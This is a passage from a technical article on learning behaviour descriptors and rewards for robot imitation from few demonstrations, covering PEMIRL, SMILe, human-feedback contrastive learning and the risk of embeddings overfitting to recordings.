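D(s, a, m) = exp f(s, a, m) / (exp f(s, a, m) + π(a | s, m)),

and the networks for the reward and the context maximise

E_E[log D(s, a, m)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a, m))] + E[log q(m|τ)].

In the last term, τ is an episode generated under the reward for context m. The term is high when q can recover m from τ, so the reward has to change with the context. Without this term, the model could ignore its code, as in InfoGAIL.

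Unlike GAIL's reward, PEMIRL's stays informative even when the learner matches the expert, because of the form of D. When D outputs 0.5, f(s, a, m) = log π(a | s, m), which is still higher for the actions the expert prefers. A new policy can therefore train on f after the adversarial game has ended.

For a new task, PEMIRL infers m from one demonstration and inserts it into the learned reward. Yu, Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL on a maze, the four-legged Ant and two manipulation tasks, and report that it inferred rewards for new tasks of similar structure from single demonstrations.

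*SMILe*, by Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, takes a similar approach. According to *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), both methods learn a policy that depends on a task code and maximise the information its episodes carry about that code. SMILe is based on maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains the expert's behaviour while assuming as little else as possible. It is also meant for new tasks with few demonstrations. SMILe was published at NeurIPS in 2019, and a reviewer for the conference noted a significant improvement over a comparable method based on behavioural cloning.

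These methods can learn from one demonstration only after the network has trained on demonstrations of enough related tasks to learn how rewards vary. If those earlier demonstrations include hopping on either leg, one new recording may be enough to show which leg is wanted. Someone with only four recordings has no such collection to train on.

Wan and colleagues say their work differs from these methods because they want a large archive of different behaviours, whereas the earlier work was meant to produce one policy that adapts to different tasks. The two aims could be combined by running a PEMIRL-style policy with many values of m to produce many behaviours, and using m as each behaviour's position in the archive. However, the reward would be reliable only for values of m close to those seen in training.

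### Asking people which behaviours are alike

People can often judge whether two movements look alike even when they can't write a formula for the difference. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses such judgements to learn the descriptor by contrastive learning, which places similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart.

In a common form of contrastive learning, a person watches three behaviours, A, B and C, and decides whether B or C is more like A. If the answer is B, the loss is

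max(0, k + ‖z_A − z_B‖ − ‖z_A − z_C‖),

where z is each behaviour's position in the learned space and k is a margin. With k = 1 and distances of 0.8 to B and 1.2 to C, the loss is 0.6. Training moves B closer to A and C further away until the distances differ by at least 1. After enough judgements, the coordinates of this space can serve as the axes of an archive.

Wan and colleagues suggest this method for learning a descriptor for their exploration bonus, with a person judging what counts as different. They did not test the combination. The bonus would need no change, because it depends only on whether an episode lands in an empty cell.

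PPGA would need more work, because it also requires a value at every step to train its descriptor directions. One could learn a function g(s) of single states and define an episode's descriptor as the average of g over its steps, as the foot-contact descriptor does with δ(s). The function should also stay fixed once the archive starts to fill, because if new judgements change it, stored policies may belong in different cells and the algorithm has to sort them again.

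How people group movements also depends on the question they are asked. They may place left-leg and right-leg hops far apart if asked which movements look alike, but together if asked which are equally skilful. The archive needs the first grouping, and the reward needs the second.

### Which data should the embedding learn from?

A designed descriptor, such as the formula for foot contact, has an advantage over all these codes because it existed before the demonstrations and so cannot have been fitted to them. An encoder trained on the demonstrations can overfit before the discriminator starts to learn.

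This risk is severe with four demonstrations, because an encoder could give each recording its own number and capture nothing about how the robot moves. Identifying one of four recordings takes only two bits, compared with about ten for one of 1,200. A tight information limit would not prevent this, because any code with room for a useful description of a gait also has room for two bits. An encoder that has to reproduce every detail of the state may also preserve irrelevant ones, such as the coloured blocks that Żołna and colleagues' discriminator memorised.

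An embedding learned from other data cannot memorise demonstrations it was not trained on. Tucker and colleagues reduced overfitting with an encoding learned from random behaviour, and Yang and colleagues' LWAIL also learned its distance from random behaviour. Both replaced the raw input to the reward model. If an embedding were added alongside the full state, the discriminator could still memorise the state.

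A Humanoid that moves at random soon falls over, so an embedding learned from its episodes may describe ways of falling in detail but barely distinguish one stride from another. Episodes from a search such as PPGA's would be more varied. Researchers could first run the search with rewards for novelty and survival alone, train the embedding on the resulting episodes, and freeze it before imitation begins. People could also judge the similarity of these episodes by answering questions of the form "is B or C more like A?" Four demonstrations allow only 12 such questions, whereas a few hundred learner episodes allow millions.

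Whatever its source, an embedding is easy to check if the expert can provide one more episode of each demonstrated gait. The embedding should place each new episode much closer to the old recording of the same gait than to recordings of the others. If it does not, it has captured incidental details of the recordings, and a discriminator that relies on it will probably learn them too.
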